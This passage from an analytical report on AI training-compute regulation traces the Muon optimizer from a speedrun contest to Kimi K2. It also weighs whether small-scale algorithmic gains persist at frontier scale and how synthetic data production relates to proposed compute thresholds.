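3. It changes the layer's parameters by a small multiple of UVᵀ.

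Without the second step, a few strong directions would dominate the update. Finding U and V exactly would take too long, so Muon scales M down to a matrix X and repeats this calculation five times, which brings the strengths close to 1:

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

The method requires only matrix multiplication, which AI chips do quickly.

### From a speed contest to Moonshot's tests

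Keller Jordan and several collaborators introduced the optimizer Muon in 2024. They developed it in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that Jordan had started. According to *Aster* (2026), competitors use eight H100s to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a collection of web text as fast as they can. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) reports that the record fell from 31.4 minutes to 24.9 when Muon replaced the previous optimizer, and then to 22.3 with refinements to Muon.

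At peak speed, eight H100s perform only 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 24.9 minutes, less than 1/800 of the compute at which the MIRI draft would require approval. The number of failed attempts is unknown, but a thousand attempts of the same length would have taken at most 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in total.

The contest is a stricter test than its size suggests. Many new optimizers appear to be improvements because their inventors compare them with a badly tuned AdamW. In a speedrun the code is public and anyone can change it, so if a well-tuned AdamW were as good as Muon, a competitor could set a record by switching back to it. Jordan, in a remark quoted by the blogger varunneal, has said that speedruns are the only evidence about optimizers he trusts. By early 2026 the record had fallen to 95.2 seconds, and AI systems had contributed a few of the most recent gains, of 0.9% to 1.6% each. But Prime Intellect,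 an AI company that ran its own agents on the task, found that they tuned well but had few new ideas.

A training race that lasts minutes rewards fast early learning. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) argues that Muon usually makes rapid progress at first and then slows down, and that gradually lowering the learning rate helps later in the run but reduces the early gains. A developer planning to train on trillions of tokens needed evidence from longer runs.

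In February 2025, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, published *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025). The researchers found that Muon's advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more data. Some parameters kept growing until the 16-bit number format could no longer represent them precisely. To fix this, they added weight decay, an old technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. They tested it by training an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, about five times the compute-optimal amount. The original Muon learned faster at first, but the version with weight decay finished with a lower loss than both the original and AdamW. They also found that the size of Muon's updates depended on the shape of each matrix, so they rescaled the updates to match the size of AdamW's.

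They then compared the two optimizers at five model sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They searched carefully for AdamW's best hyperparameters and reused them for Muon. Muon needed 52% of AdamW's FLOP to reach the same loss, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9. The largest of these runs took about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the 6ND rule.

The gain might shrink as compute increases. The fitted curves are 2.506 × C^−0.052 for Muon and 2.608 × C^−0.054 for AdamW, so AdamW's loss falls slightly faster. If the curves held over a thousandfold increase in compute, Muon would need 68% of AdamW's compute instead of 52%. The difference between the exponents is too small to be strong evidence that the gain shrinks, but it doesn't suggest that the gain grows. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found a much smaller gain. It compared the optimizers on models with 100 million to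 4 billion parameters, and Muon needed 10 to 15% fewer tokens to reach the same loss, a gain of at most 1.2 times. The advantage held or grew when the models processed more tokens between updates. Small runs were therefore enough to show that Muon was better than AdamW, but the size of the gain remained uncertain.

For a more realistic test, Moonshot trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 2.24 billion of its 15.3 billion parameters for each token. After 1.2 trillion tokens, it compared Moonlight with a copy trained using AdamW. Moonlight solved 37.2% of HumanEval programming tasks and the copy solved 29.3%, but the two were almost equal on the MMLU exam questions, and the copy did better on one reasoning benchmark. Moonshot continued training Moonlight to 5.7 trillion tokens, or about 7.7 × 10²² FLOP.

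Liu and colleagues also used Muon to fine-tune an already trained model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The model scored slightly lower than when fine-tuned with AdamW on all four benchmarks they reported. Muon is therefore mostly useful for new pre-training runs.

### Kimi K2 and the problems of scale

Moonshot found another problem while developing its next model. A transformer compares tokens and scores how strongly each should influence the next prediction. In a trial with 9 billion active parameters out of 53 billion, the largest scores rose above 1,000, a level that usually makes training unstable. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that this happened more often with Muon than with AdamW. The engineers added a rule called QK-Clip, which scales down the responsible parameters whenever a score passes 100. With this rule, they trained Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion per token,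 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss.

The report doesn't give the length of the trial, but it was probably well below MIRI's ban threshold, which a model with 9 billion active parameters would reach only after training on 18 trillion tokens. A team that could only train models of one or two billion parameters might have missed the problem and first met it in the middle of an expensive run.

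| Work on Muon | Training compute per run (FLOP) | Status under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Speedrun record | at most 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | no approval needed |
| Scaling-law runs | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ to 3.5 × 10²⁰ | no approval needed |
| Weight-decay test | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | no approval needed |
| AdamW copy of Moonlight | 1.6 × 10²² | approval needed |
| Moonlight | 7.7 × 10²² | approval needed |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | banned |

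Kimi K2 took at least 250,000 times as much compute as the speedrun record in which Muon first appeared. The tests in between used about 10²³ FLOP in total, or 3% of K2's training compute, excluding the search for AdamW's hyperparameters and the 53-billion-parameter trial. If Muon's gain held at K2's size, it saved between three and almost thirty times as much compute as those tests used, depending on whose estimate of the gain is right. The K2 run showed that Muon could be stable at that scale, but Moonshot never trained a second K2 with AdamW to measure how much Muon helped.

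Moonshot also used small runs to settle much of K2's architecture. Its engineers varied the number of experts, the sub-networks among which a mixture-of-experts model chooses for each token, in what *Kimi K2* calls small-scale experiments. They chose a design with 384 experts, of which 8 are active, and estimated that a design with 64 would need 1.69 times as much compute to reach the same loss. To choose the number of attention heads, the units that compare tokens, they used runs of 1.2 × 10²⁰ to 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Doubling the heads lowered the loss by only 0.5 to 1.2% and would have greatly increased the compute needed to run the model on long texts, so they kept the smaller number. The final training run used more than 3,000 times as much compute as any of these.

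Some of the remaining work needed many chips rather than many FLOP. Large developers split each matrix among several chips, but Muon needs the whole matrix to compute an update. *Dion* (2025), a paper on a related optimizer, estimated that with the software then available, Muon's calculations would take about 24 seconds per step for a model like the largest Llama 3, because many chips would repeat the same work. Over the million or so steps of that run, the calculations would take nine months. In theory, Muon should add only about 0.5% to the computation. Better software has since closed most of the gap. NVIDIA measured the training speed of Kimi K2 on 256 of its GB300 chips and found that the model's own calculations ran about 2% slower with Muon than with AdamW. Engineers can make such measurements in a few training steps, so the measurements would hardly count under a rule based only on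 run size.

Z.ai soon followed Moonshot and used Muon for its GLM 4.5 model, as varunneal reports. Kimi (2026) announced Kimi K3, a successor to K2 with 2.8 trillion parameters, trained with a variant of Muon that optimizes each attention head separately. The model uses 104 billion parameters per token, according to the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026).

Muon is an example chosen in hindsight because it succeeded, so we can't infer from it how many promising ideas from small contests fail in larger tests. Under MIRI's thresholds, Jordan could have invented Muon and Moonshot could have added weight decay without anyone's approval. Moonlight would have needed the inspectors' approval, and only Kimi K2 would have been illegal. Moonshot wanted to release K2 as a product anyway, so the last stage of validation cost the company little extra. Under a cap, nobody could legally train such models, and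 methods that had passed every permitted test would not be tried at full scale until the cap was lifted or someone broke it.

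## Do improvements found at small scale still pay off in frontier training?

A developer would have to train a frontier model twice, with and without a new method, to find out how much compute the method saves at that scale. Moonshot didn't do this for Muon. Developers usually assume that a gain they measured on small models will carry over to large ones. Some gains carry over roughly unchanged, others shrink, and a few of the most important have grown as runs got larger.

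### Parallel and diverging loss curves

When developers balance model size and data well, the loss depends on compute alone:

L = E + K/C^s

E is again the loss that no model can remove. K sets the level of the remaining loss, and s sets how fast it falls as compute, C, increases. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the remaining loss is a straight line that slopes down more steeply when s is larger. A better method has a lower line, and the horizontal distance between its line and the original method's is the compute-equivalent gain.

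If a method lowers K but doesn't change s, the lines are parallel and the improvement is the same at every scale. A gain of 3 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP is still a gain of 3 at 10²⁶ FLOP.

If a method raises s, the lines diverge, and the improvement is scale-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the gain as a function, f(C). A model trained with the old method on C FLOP reaches the same loss as a model trained with the new method on C/f(C) FLOP. Setting the two losses equal gives:

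f(C) = (K_old/K_new)^(1/s_new) × C^(1 − s_old/s_new)

If the slopes are equal, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is constant. If the new method has the steeper slope, the gain grows with compute. With an exponent of 0.25, for example, a gain of 3 at 10²⁰ FLOP becomes a gain of about 95 at 10²⁶. Lines with different slopes can also cross, so a new method may do worse than its predecessor in small runs and better in large ones.

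### From LSTMs to Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain an estimate by Anson Ho and others that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They began with ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older one and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

Most of the effects were small. Normalizing before each block instead of after it gave a gain of 1.87, and the AdamW optimizer gave 1.67 over a simpler predecessor. Rotary position encoding, which represents each token's position in the text, gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than a 5% difference.

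The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four of the changes predicts a 3.55-fold combined gain, but when Gundlach and colleagues undid all four at once, the difference was only 1.33-fold. They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one token at a time, and found a total gain of 7.9-fold at this scale, including the change of architecture. Adding published estimates for better datasets, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs raised the total to about 76-fold, still 290 times too small to explain the 22,000.

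The missing factor could come from differences in slope, so the researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The slope s was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a Transformer with components from around 2017, and 0.093 for a modern one. Most of the change came with the move from LSTMs to Transformers, and years of later refinements hardly added to it. With these slopes, the Transformer's advantage roughly triples each time compute increases a hundredfold.

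Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a training run in 2023. At that size, the move to Transformers gives a gain of 352 times. The Chinchilla correction, which rebalanced model size and data, gives 3.7 times, and the scale-independent improvements give 2.6 times. These gains multiply to about 3,360, leaving a factor of 6.5 unexplained. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes, Transformers and the Chinchilla correction, account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain.

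### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Anson Ho, whose own estimate the study tried to explain, reviewed an earlier version of it for Epoch AI. He found scale-dependence plausible but the evidence limited, because it came mainly from one study that extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude. The slopes might also change over that range.

In the revised text, the estimated total gain depends heavily on the slopes. It could range from 485 to 35,860 if the difference between the LSTM's slope and the Transformer's is 25% smaller or larger than measured and the curves still pass through the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in every case. A badly tuned LSTM would also exaggerate the difference in slopes, much as poor tuning of small models misled Kaplan's team. Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier research on scaling LSTMs,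 and they concede that better hyperparameters might narrow the gap.

Ho also objected that the study took its estimate for data from the literature and left out post-training. AI models had kept improving over the previous year even though training compute had grown little. He thought better data explained this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms did.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data gave a gain of 12.0, and newer recipes a gain of 3.7. But Patel and Han warn that their runs were too small to reveal many scale-dependent gains, and that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text. The balance between data and algorithms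 could therefore be quite different at frontier scale.

Results from released models can't answer this question either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress from benchmark scores, but leaves to future work the question of whether that progress depends on scale, because too few comparable models differ enough in training compute.

### A second test on small GPT models

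In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested individual changes on two versions of nanoGPT, a compact copy of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each version for 50,000 steps and measured the gain from a change by comparing how many steps the model took to reach the same loss with and without it. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

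| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Multi-query attention saves memory by letting attention heads share some of their data, and sparse attention connects each token to only some of the earlier ones. Sanderson and colleagues had classed both as compute-dependent, their term for scale-dependent, and both did better in the larger model. They had classed the other three as compute-independent and took the results as confirmation, because layer normalization and rotary encoding helped at both sizes. They conclude that restricting hardware would not stop algorithmic progress.

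The table supports the paper's classification less strongly than the paper suggests. The combined gain of the supposedly scale-independent changes fell by almost half when the model doubled in size. The runs were also short compared with the about 600,000 steps it takes to train the full-size nanoGPT model to convergence, so the gains may partly reflect faster early learning. In the larger model, both compute-dependent changes reached a lower loss than the baseline ever did, so by the paper's definition their gains should be at least 1, not 0.93 and 0.96. Correcting this would strengthen the evidence that these changes improve with scale, but two model sizes are too few to estimate a slope.

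### Gains that shrink

With optimizers, it is hard to tell a gain that shrinks with scale from a tuning problem. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, tuning each separately. The best alternatives, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times faster than AdamW in models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times faster in models with 1.2 billion. If the decline continued, the advantage would soon disappear as models grew.

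Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspected that the larger models had poor settings. They worked out how the learning rate and weight decay should change with a network's width and depth. With these rules, Muon and two similar optimizers kept a roughly 1.4-fold gain from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the gain quickly vanished as the models grew. A small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute, so slight mistuning is enough to hide a real improvement.

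All of these models were small enough to train below MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP. A shared facility could support this kind of work, which would help frontier developers by identifying which gains persist at larger scale and producing the rules needed to preserve them.

### Who gains as runs grow

A scale-dependent improvement is most valuable to whoever trains the largest models. The table below starts from the 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues calculated for the Transformer and uses their fitted slopes to estimate the gain at larger and smaller scales. The last column uses their formula for the Chinchilla correction. The middle column's values above about 10¹⁷ FLOP are extrapolated.

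| Compute with the older method (FLOP) | Gain from Transformers over LSTMs | Gain from the Chinchilla correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 34 | 1.1 |
| 10²⁰ | 110 | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 330 | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 18 |
| 10²⁶ | 3,200 | 130 |

The Chinchilla correction to Kaplan's scaling advice would make little difference to a university group working at 10²⁰ FLOP, but a company at 10²⁶ FLOP that ignored it would waste more than 99% of its compute. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has raised efficiency by a factor of tens of thousands for frontier developers, while for small developers algorithms have improved at a pace closer to that of hardware.

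Mixture-of-experts designs may also belong in this group. Gundlach and colleagues gave them a constant gain of at most 2x, but *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that their advantage over ordinary Transformers grows with compute. It predicted a gain of more than 7x at 10²² FLOP for the best configurations.

There is evidence that small developers benefit more than this. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mostly to more compute, and finds that better methods have their largest effects below the frontier. The compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. That figure combines industry-wide advances with the techniques of particular developers and the peculiarities of individual models. It is also based on benchmark performance, which better data can improve a great deal in a small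 model, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed dataset. So a facility's users might still build much better small models each year, even if the architectural ideas they discover are worth more to others.

When a method's gain grows with scale, most of the benefit can fall outside a facility that limits run size. Suppose a user finds a method that makes training twice as efficient at 10²¹ FLOP, and the gain grows with compute as C^0.25. A developer outside the cap, or one waiting for it to end, would get a gain of about 36 at 10²⁶ FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* similarly argues that an idea that saves a factor of 3 today might save a factor of 100 if developers first apply it years later, in much larger runs.

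Much of the past growth in efficiency, however, needed no new research. Once developers had the Transformer, its advantage over the LSTM grew each time they trained a bigger model. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs. They find no improvement when they compare the same series with ordinary Transformers, assuming a constant twofold gain. A cap on run size would stop this kind of growth whether or not a facility existed. Forethought therefore argues that if most progress depends on scale, a hard cap works better than its designers expected. It adds that this weakens the case for also restricting research, as the MIRI draft does. The argument applies only while the cap is in place, because a facility could find the next idea whose advantage grows with scale, and that idea would become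 more valuable to frontier training once large runs resumed.

### Can small runs reveal a scale-dependent idea?

The Transformer could easily have been developed at such a facility. Barnett estimates that its inventors used about 250 times less compute than MIRI's monitoring threshold, and even those small runs showed its advantage over earlier designs. Sanderson and colleagues point out that the smaller of the two original models used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to match the best earlier systems at English-to-French translation, the strongest of which had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹. The larger model used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match an ensemble that had used 1.2 × 10²¹. These comparisons imply that the Transformer reduced the compute needed for translation by a factor of between 20 and 50.

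Gundlach and colleagues warn that an improvement that depends on scale can look modest, or even harmful, in a small test, so limits on compute could prevent researchers from discovering it as well as from using it. Ho reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many ideas with the opposite problem, which look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

Researchers can reduce the risk by measuring how a gain changes with scale, as well as its size at one scale. Gundlach and colleagues found the difference in scaling between LSTMs and Transformers with eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip. Their final experiments took three days, which is less than 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP even at the chips' peak speed. But they already knew which architecture had won, and their estimate of its advantage at 2023 scale still spans a factor of more than 70. A team with an unfamiliar design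 could learn that its gain seemed to grow with scale, but not whether the design would reduce the compute needed for a frontier run by a factor of 5 or 300.

Researchers disagree about how much compute a convincing test needs. Josephson, who worked on the nanoGPT study, suggests in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far. He concludes that the companies with the most compute have a large advantage in finding such advances. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could improve itself, objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though few organizations could afford frontier runs. Josephson replied that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to reveal a compute-dependent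 improvement.

If Josephson is right, a limit on run size could still allow the mid-sized experiments that he credits with finding the most valuable ideas. An experiment of 10²² FLOP takes about three days on a hundred H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. Under the MIRI draft it would need inspection at most, and a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would allow runs a hundred times larger. Few academic groups can afford such experiments now, but a shared facility with a thousand H100s would make them routine.

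A long-lasting cap might also change which ideas researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that past algorithms may have favoured large runs because developers expected their compute to keep growing. Under a lasting cap, researchers would have less reason to look for such methods and might instead find ways to make ever better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The weak record of small-scale improvements would then be a poor guide to what a facility's users could achieve. But researchers who expected the cap to end would still have a reason to look for methods whose gains grow quickly with compute, and could test them in the same small runs.

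## How does synthetic data made today feed later training runs?

A facility that limits the size of training runs can still produce data for much larger ones. A developer can store synthetic data and train any model on it, even years later. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compare generating synthetic data to building an ordinary dataset, because the data's value doesn't depend on any particular training run.

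### How developers make it

The simplest method is to have a language model rewrite web pages. A program gives the model a page and an instruction, saves the answer, and repeats this for millions of pages. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), a study led by the AI company Hugging Face, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues had models turn pages into tutorials, lists of frequently asked questions, tables with a question attached, and mathematical word problems with worked solutions. Developers then usually mix the rewritten text with ordinary web text.

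In mathematics and programming, developers can also generate problems with checked answers:

1. A model writes new problems or variations on existing ones.
2. It attempts each problem several times.
3. A program checks the results by running the code or comparing the answer with a known one. If there is no known answer, the developer may accept the one that most attempts agree on.
4. The developer keeps the solutions that pass, including their reasoning.

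A model that solves a hard problem once in twenty attempts can produce a dataset of mostly correct solutions if a check filters out the failed attempts. Reinforcement-learning environments apply similar checks during training.

Models can also grade existing text. A large model scores a sample of documents, a small classifier learns to imitate the scores, and the classifier then sorts the whole collection. Niklaus and colleagues used a classifier based on scores from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which rated web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Models they trained on pages rated 4 or 5 averaged 11.8 out of 100 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 8.8 for models trained on pages rated 0 or 1.

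In distillation, a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher". Ordinary training penalizes a model by −ln p for the token that actually came next. In the original form of distillation, the penalty covers every possible next token:

−Σ q ln p

Here q is the teacher's probability for each token and p is the student's. The student learns which other tokens the teacher gave a high probability, as well as which token came next. Developers who can access the teacher only through a public service usually don't see all its probabilities, so they train on the text it generates. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing this on a large scale, and Denain and Wu report that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models.

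Distillation can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training compute. But the teacher had to be trained first. A capped facility could only distil from models that already existed or that it was allowed to train, which limits what distillation could add to a future frontier model. Rewriting and answer-checking depend less on having a stronger model.

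### The cost of a trillion tokens

Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, because the model doesn't adjust its parameters afterwards. Generating D tokens with a model of N parameters therefore takes about:

C = 2ND

This is a third of the compute needed to train the same model on those tokens. If a 70-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens, the total is:

2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP

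That is 14 times the compute threshold above which a training run would need approval under the MIRI draft, but all of it is inference, which doesn't count toward the threshold.

The chip time is longer than the formula suggests, because the model must also read the source text and chips generate text less efficiently than they train. Niklaus and colleagues estimate that REWIRE, an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens rewritten by a 70-billion-parameter model, took about 352,000 H100-hours. At that rate, a facility with a thousand H100s would need 37 days to generate a trillion tokens. Their own 486-billion-token dataset, FinePhrase, took about 14,700 H100-hours, because they used a model with only 1.7 billion parameters. The same facility could have generated it in 15 hours.

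These amounts of compute are small compared with a frontier training run. If an 8-billion-parameter model had rewritten a third of the 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model, the rewriting would have taken about 8.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.2% of the compute used to train the Llama model.

### How much rewritten text improves training

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta and Virginia Tech, compared ordinary web text, rewritten web text, and textbook chapters that a model wrote from a topic. It used more than a thousand models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. When the data budget was large, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten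 text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbook chapters alone was notably worse.

The web text in this comparison was unfiltered. Frontier developers already filter theirs, so they would probably gain less than a factor of 5 to 10. That factor also excludes the compute used to generate the data. The 7-billion-parameter generator took about 14 billion FLOP per token, while training a billion-parameter model on that token took 6 billion. Counting the compute used to generate a third of the training tokens reduces the gain to a factor of about 3 to 6. A later run that reuses the stored data gets the full gain because the data doesn't have to be generated again.

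Niklaus and colleagues used stronger web datasets for comparison. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks. In the results below, a model with a billion parameters rewrote the text, and each mixture was half rewritten text and half highly rated web pages.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Highly rated web pages | 11.8 |
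| DCLM, the best web dataset tested | 13.8 |
| Tutorials only | 12.3 |
| Mixture with tutorials | 14.3 |
| Mixture with tables | 14.8 |
| Mixture with mathematical problems | 15.3 |
| Mixture with tutorials made from poorly rated pages | 13.0 |

Replacing half of the good web pages with tutorials based on bad ones raised the score from 11.8 to 13.0. This result matters most for the supply of data, because it means rewriting can make use of text that developers would otherwise throw away. However, most of the older rewriting methods that Niklaus and colleagues tested, such as summaries and Wikipedia-style paraphrases, did worse than DCLM.

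The model that generates the data doesn't have to be large. Kang and colleagues found that text rewritten by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was better than text rewritten by a 3-billion-parameter one, but that a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, increasing the model's size beyond a billion parameters mostly brought no improvement, except with one complicated set of instructions, which worked better with 4 billion. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, also found that a better rewriting model doesn't reliably produce better data. A cap that kept researchers from training large new models would therefore hardly affect this kind of work.

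### Does it help larger models?

The biggest run in the two larger studies used roughly 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about an eighth of MIRI's monitoring threshold, so the studies' relevance to frontier training depends on whether the gains persist as models grow.

Studies disagree on whether synthetic data helps large models more or less than small ones. When Kang and colleagues extrapolated from models with up to 3 billion parameters, all trained on 50 billion tokens, synthetic data looked less useful for large models, which also tolerated less of it. Niklaus and colleagues found a similar gain, between 4.7 and 5.2 points, at all four model sizes they tested. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that synthetic data helped the larger model more, lowering the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by at least 0.06 more than that of a 300-million-parameter one.

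The amount of real data may explain part of the disagreement. The megadocs experiment had only 200 million tokens of real text, which even a small model would soon use up. Frontier developers have far more text, but they also train on far more. According to Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, developers train some frontier models on up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount of data, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. If good web text runs short, synthetic data becomes more valuable to them.

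Developers of large models already use synthetic data. Niklaus and colleagues report that Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 are among several recent models trained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens, and that NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC project rewrote two trillion. Meta has described a separate stage between pre-training and post-training that uses synthetic reasoning data. According to Kang and colleagues, the Phi-4 team found synthetic data most helpful for reasoning in long training runs, where more web text added little, but acknowledged that it could leave a model with weaker factual knowledge. These disclosures show that developers consider synthetic data worth using, but they don't compare a frontier model with a second one trained without it.

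### Repetitive data and narrow gains

Synthetic text tends to be less varied than human writing. Niklaus and colleagues compared 1,000 math problems from each of two 1.7-billion-parameter generators. Qwen 3 followed the instructions every time, but 115 of its outputs began with the same introduction. SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68% of the time and never used the same opening more than three times, yet its data trained better models. The result suggests that a generator can be too consistent, although part of SmolLM2's advantage may have come from its own training, which included rewriting tasks.

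Researchers have also warned of model collapse, a decline in quality when models train on the output of earlier models. One earlier experiment found signs of it when only 1% of the training data was synthetic. Kang and colleagues found no such damage from rewritten web text, but the textbook chapters raised the loss as the theory predicts, especially with small data budgets. They tested only one generation of models, so their study couldn't detect errors that might accumulate if users of a shared facility built each year's dataset with models trained on the previous year's.

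Some of the measured gains may also come from teaching models the format of a test. In Niklaus and colleagues' study, rewriting pages as tables with questions raised the score on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, by 18.7 points. Because the average covers 12 benchmarks, this gain alone raises it by about 1.6 points. The same data lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 9.3 to 7.7. Differences in measurement could also explain why the studies found different mixtures to be best. Kang and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text and found that about 30% synthetic data worked best, while Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks and got their best results with 60 to 80%.

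Training for a specific subject can produce even larger but narrower improvements. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, rose from 45% to 68% after training on synthetic data with about 2% of its original compute. They caution that such small models still seem to lack larger models' ability to reason across different fields.

### Is most algorithmic progress really better data?

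Estimates of algorithmic progress usually include gains from better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that data accounts for much of this progress. His main example is Qwen 3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen 3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge also points to AI companies' spending on data. Two of their suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

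Millidge concedes that he has no detailed evidence for his explanation, and Qwen 3 also trained on more data than Llama 2. If he is right, some of the progress is narrow. He compares Qwen 3 to a child whose parents relentlessly prepared it for an exam, and thinks Llama 2 might still retain more information about obscure forum posts that nobody tests.

Anson Ho, who reviewed the argument for Epoch AI, thinks synthetic data and distillation are its strongest part, because they can greatly reduce the compute a model needs. But some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress, so he isn't convinced that better data is enough to explain the estimates.

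Millidge proposed testing this by combining old and new training recipes with old and new datasets, and Patel and Han later did so on a small scale. They found that newer data produced a larger gain than newer recipes, and that the two gains were mostly independent. Adding a fixed effect for each dataset to a fixed effect for each recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. If this holds at larger scales, a good dataset made today would still be useful years from now to developers with different architectures and optimizers.

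Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data. Most of the newer datasets they used were better selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the gains from selecting from the same archive are limited. They also argue that compute savings understate the value of better recipes, many of which made it possible to train large models at all.

### Which rules count generated data?

Erben and colleagues recommend counting computation towards a model's training total only if it directly updates the model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, meets the second condition. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move and about 10¹¹ to train on it, so leaving out generation would miss more than 99% of the compute. Ordinary synthetic data meets neither condition, so the compute used to generate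 it would not count. Erben and colleagues add that it is hard to tell which model wrote a dataset, and that the compute per useful sample depends on how many samples the developer rejected.

The European Commission (2025) took a broader approach in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published that July. When checking whether a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, a provider must include the compute used to generate any synthetic data that isn't public. If a model generates 100 samples and the provider trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. A developer that used a 70-billion-parameter model and kept a tenth of its output would add 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 14% of the threshold, for every trillion tokens in the final dataset. For models below the threshold, only the compute that directly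 updates their parameters counts.

The guidelines exempt publicly available synthetic data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. They also exempt failed experiments in data generation and the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation. FinePhrase is public, so a company could train on all 486 billion tokens without counting the compute used to generate them. Every developer could do the same with datasets published by a shared facility.

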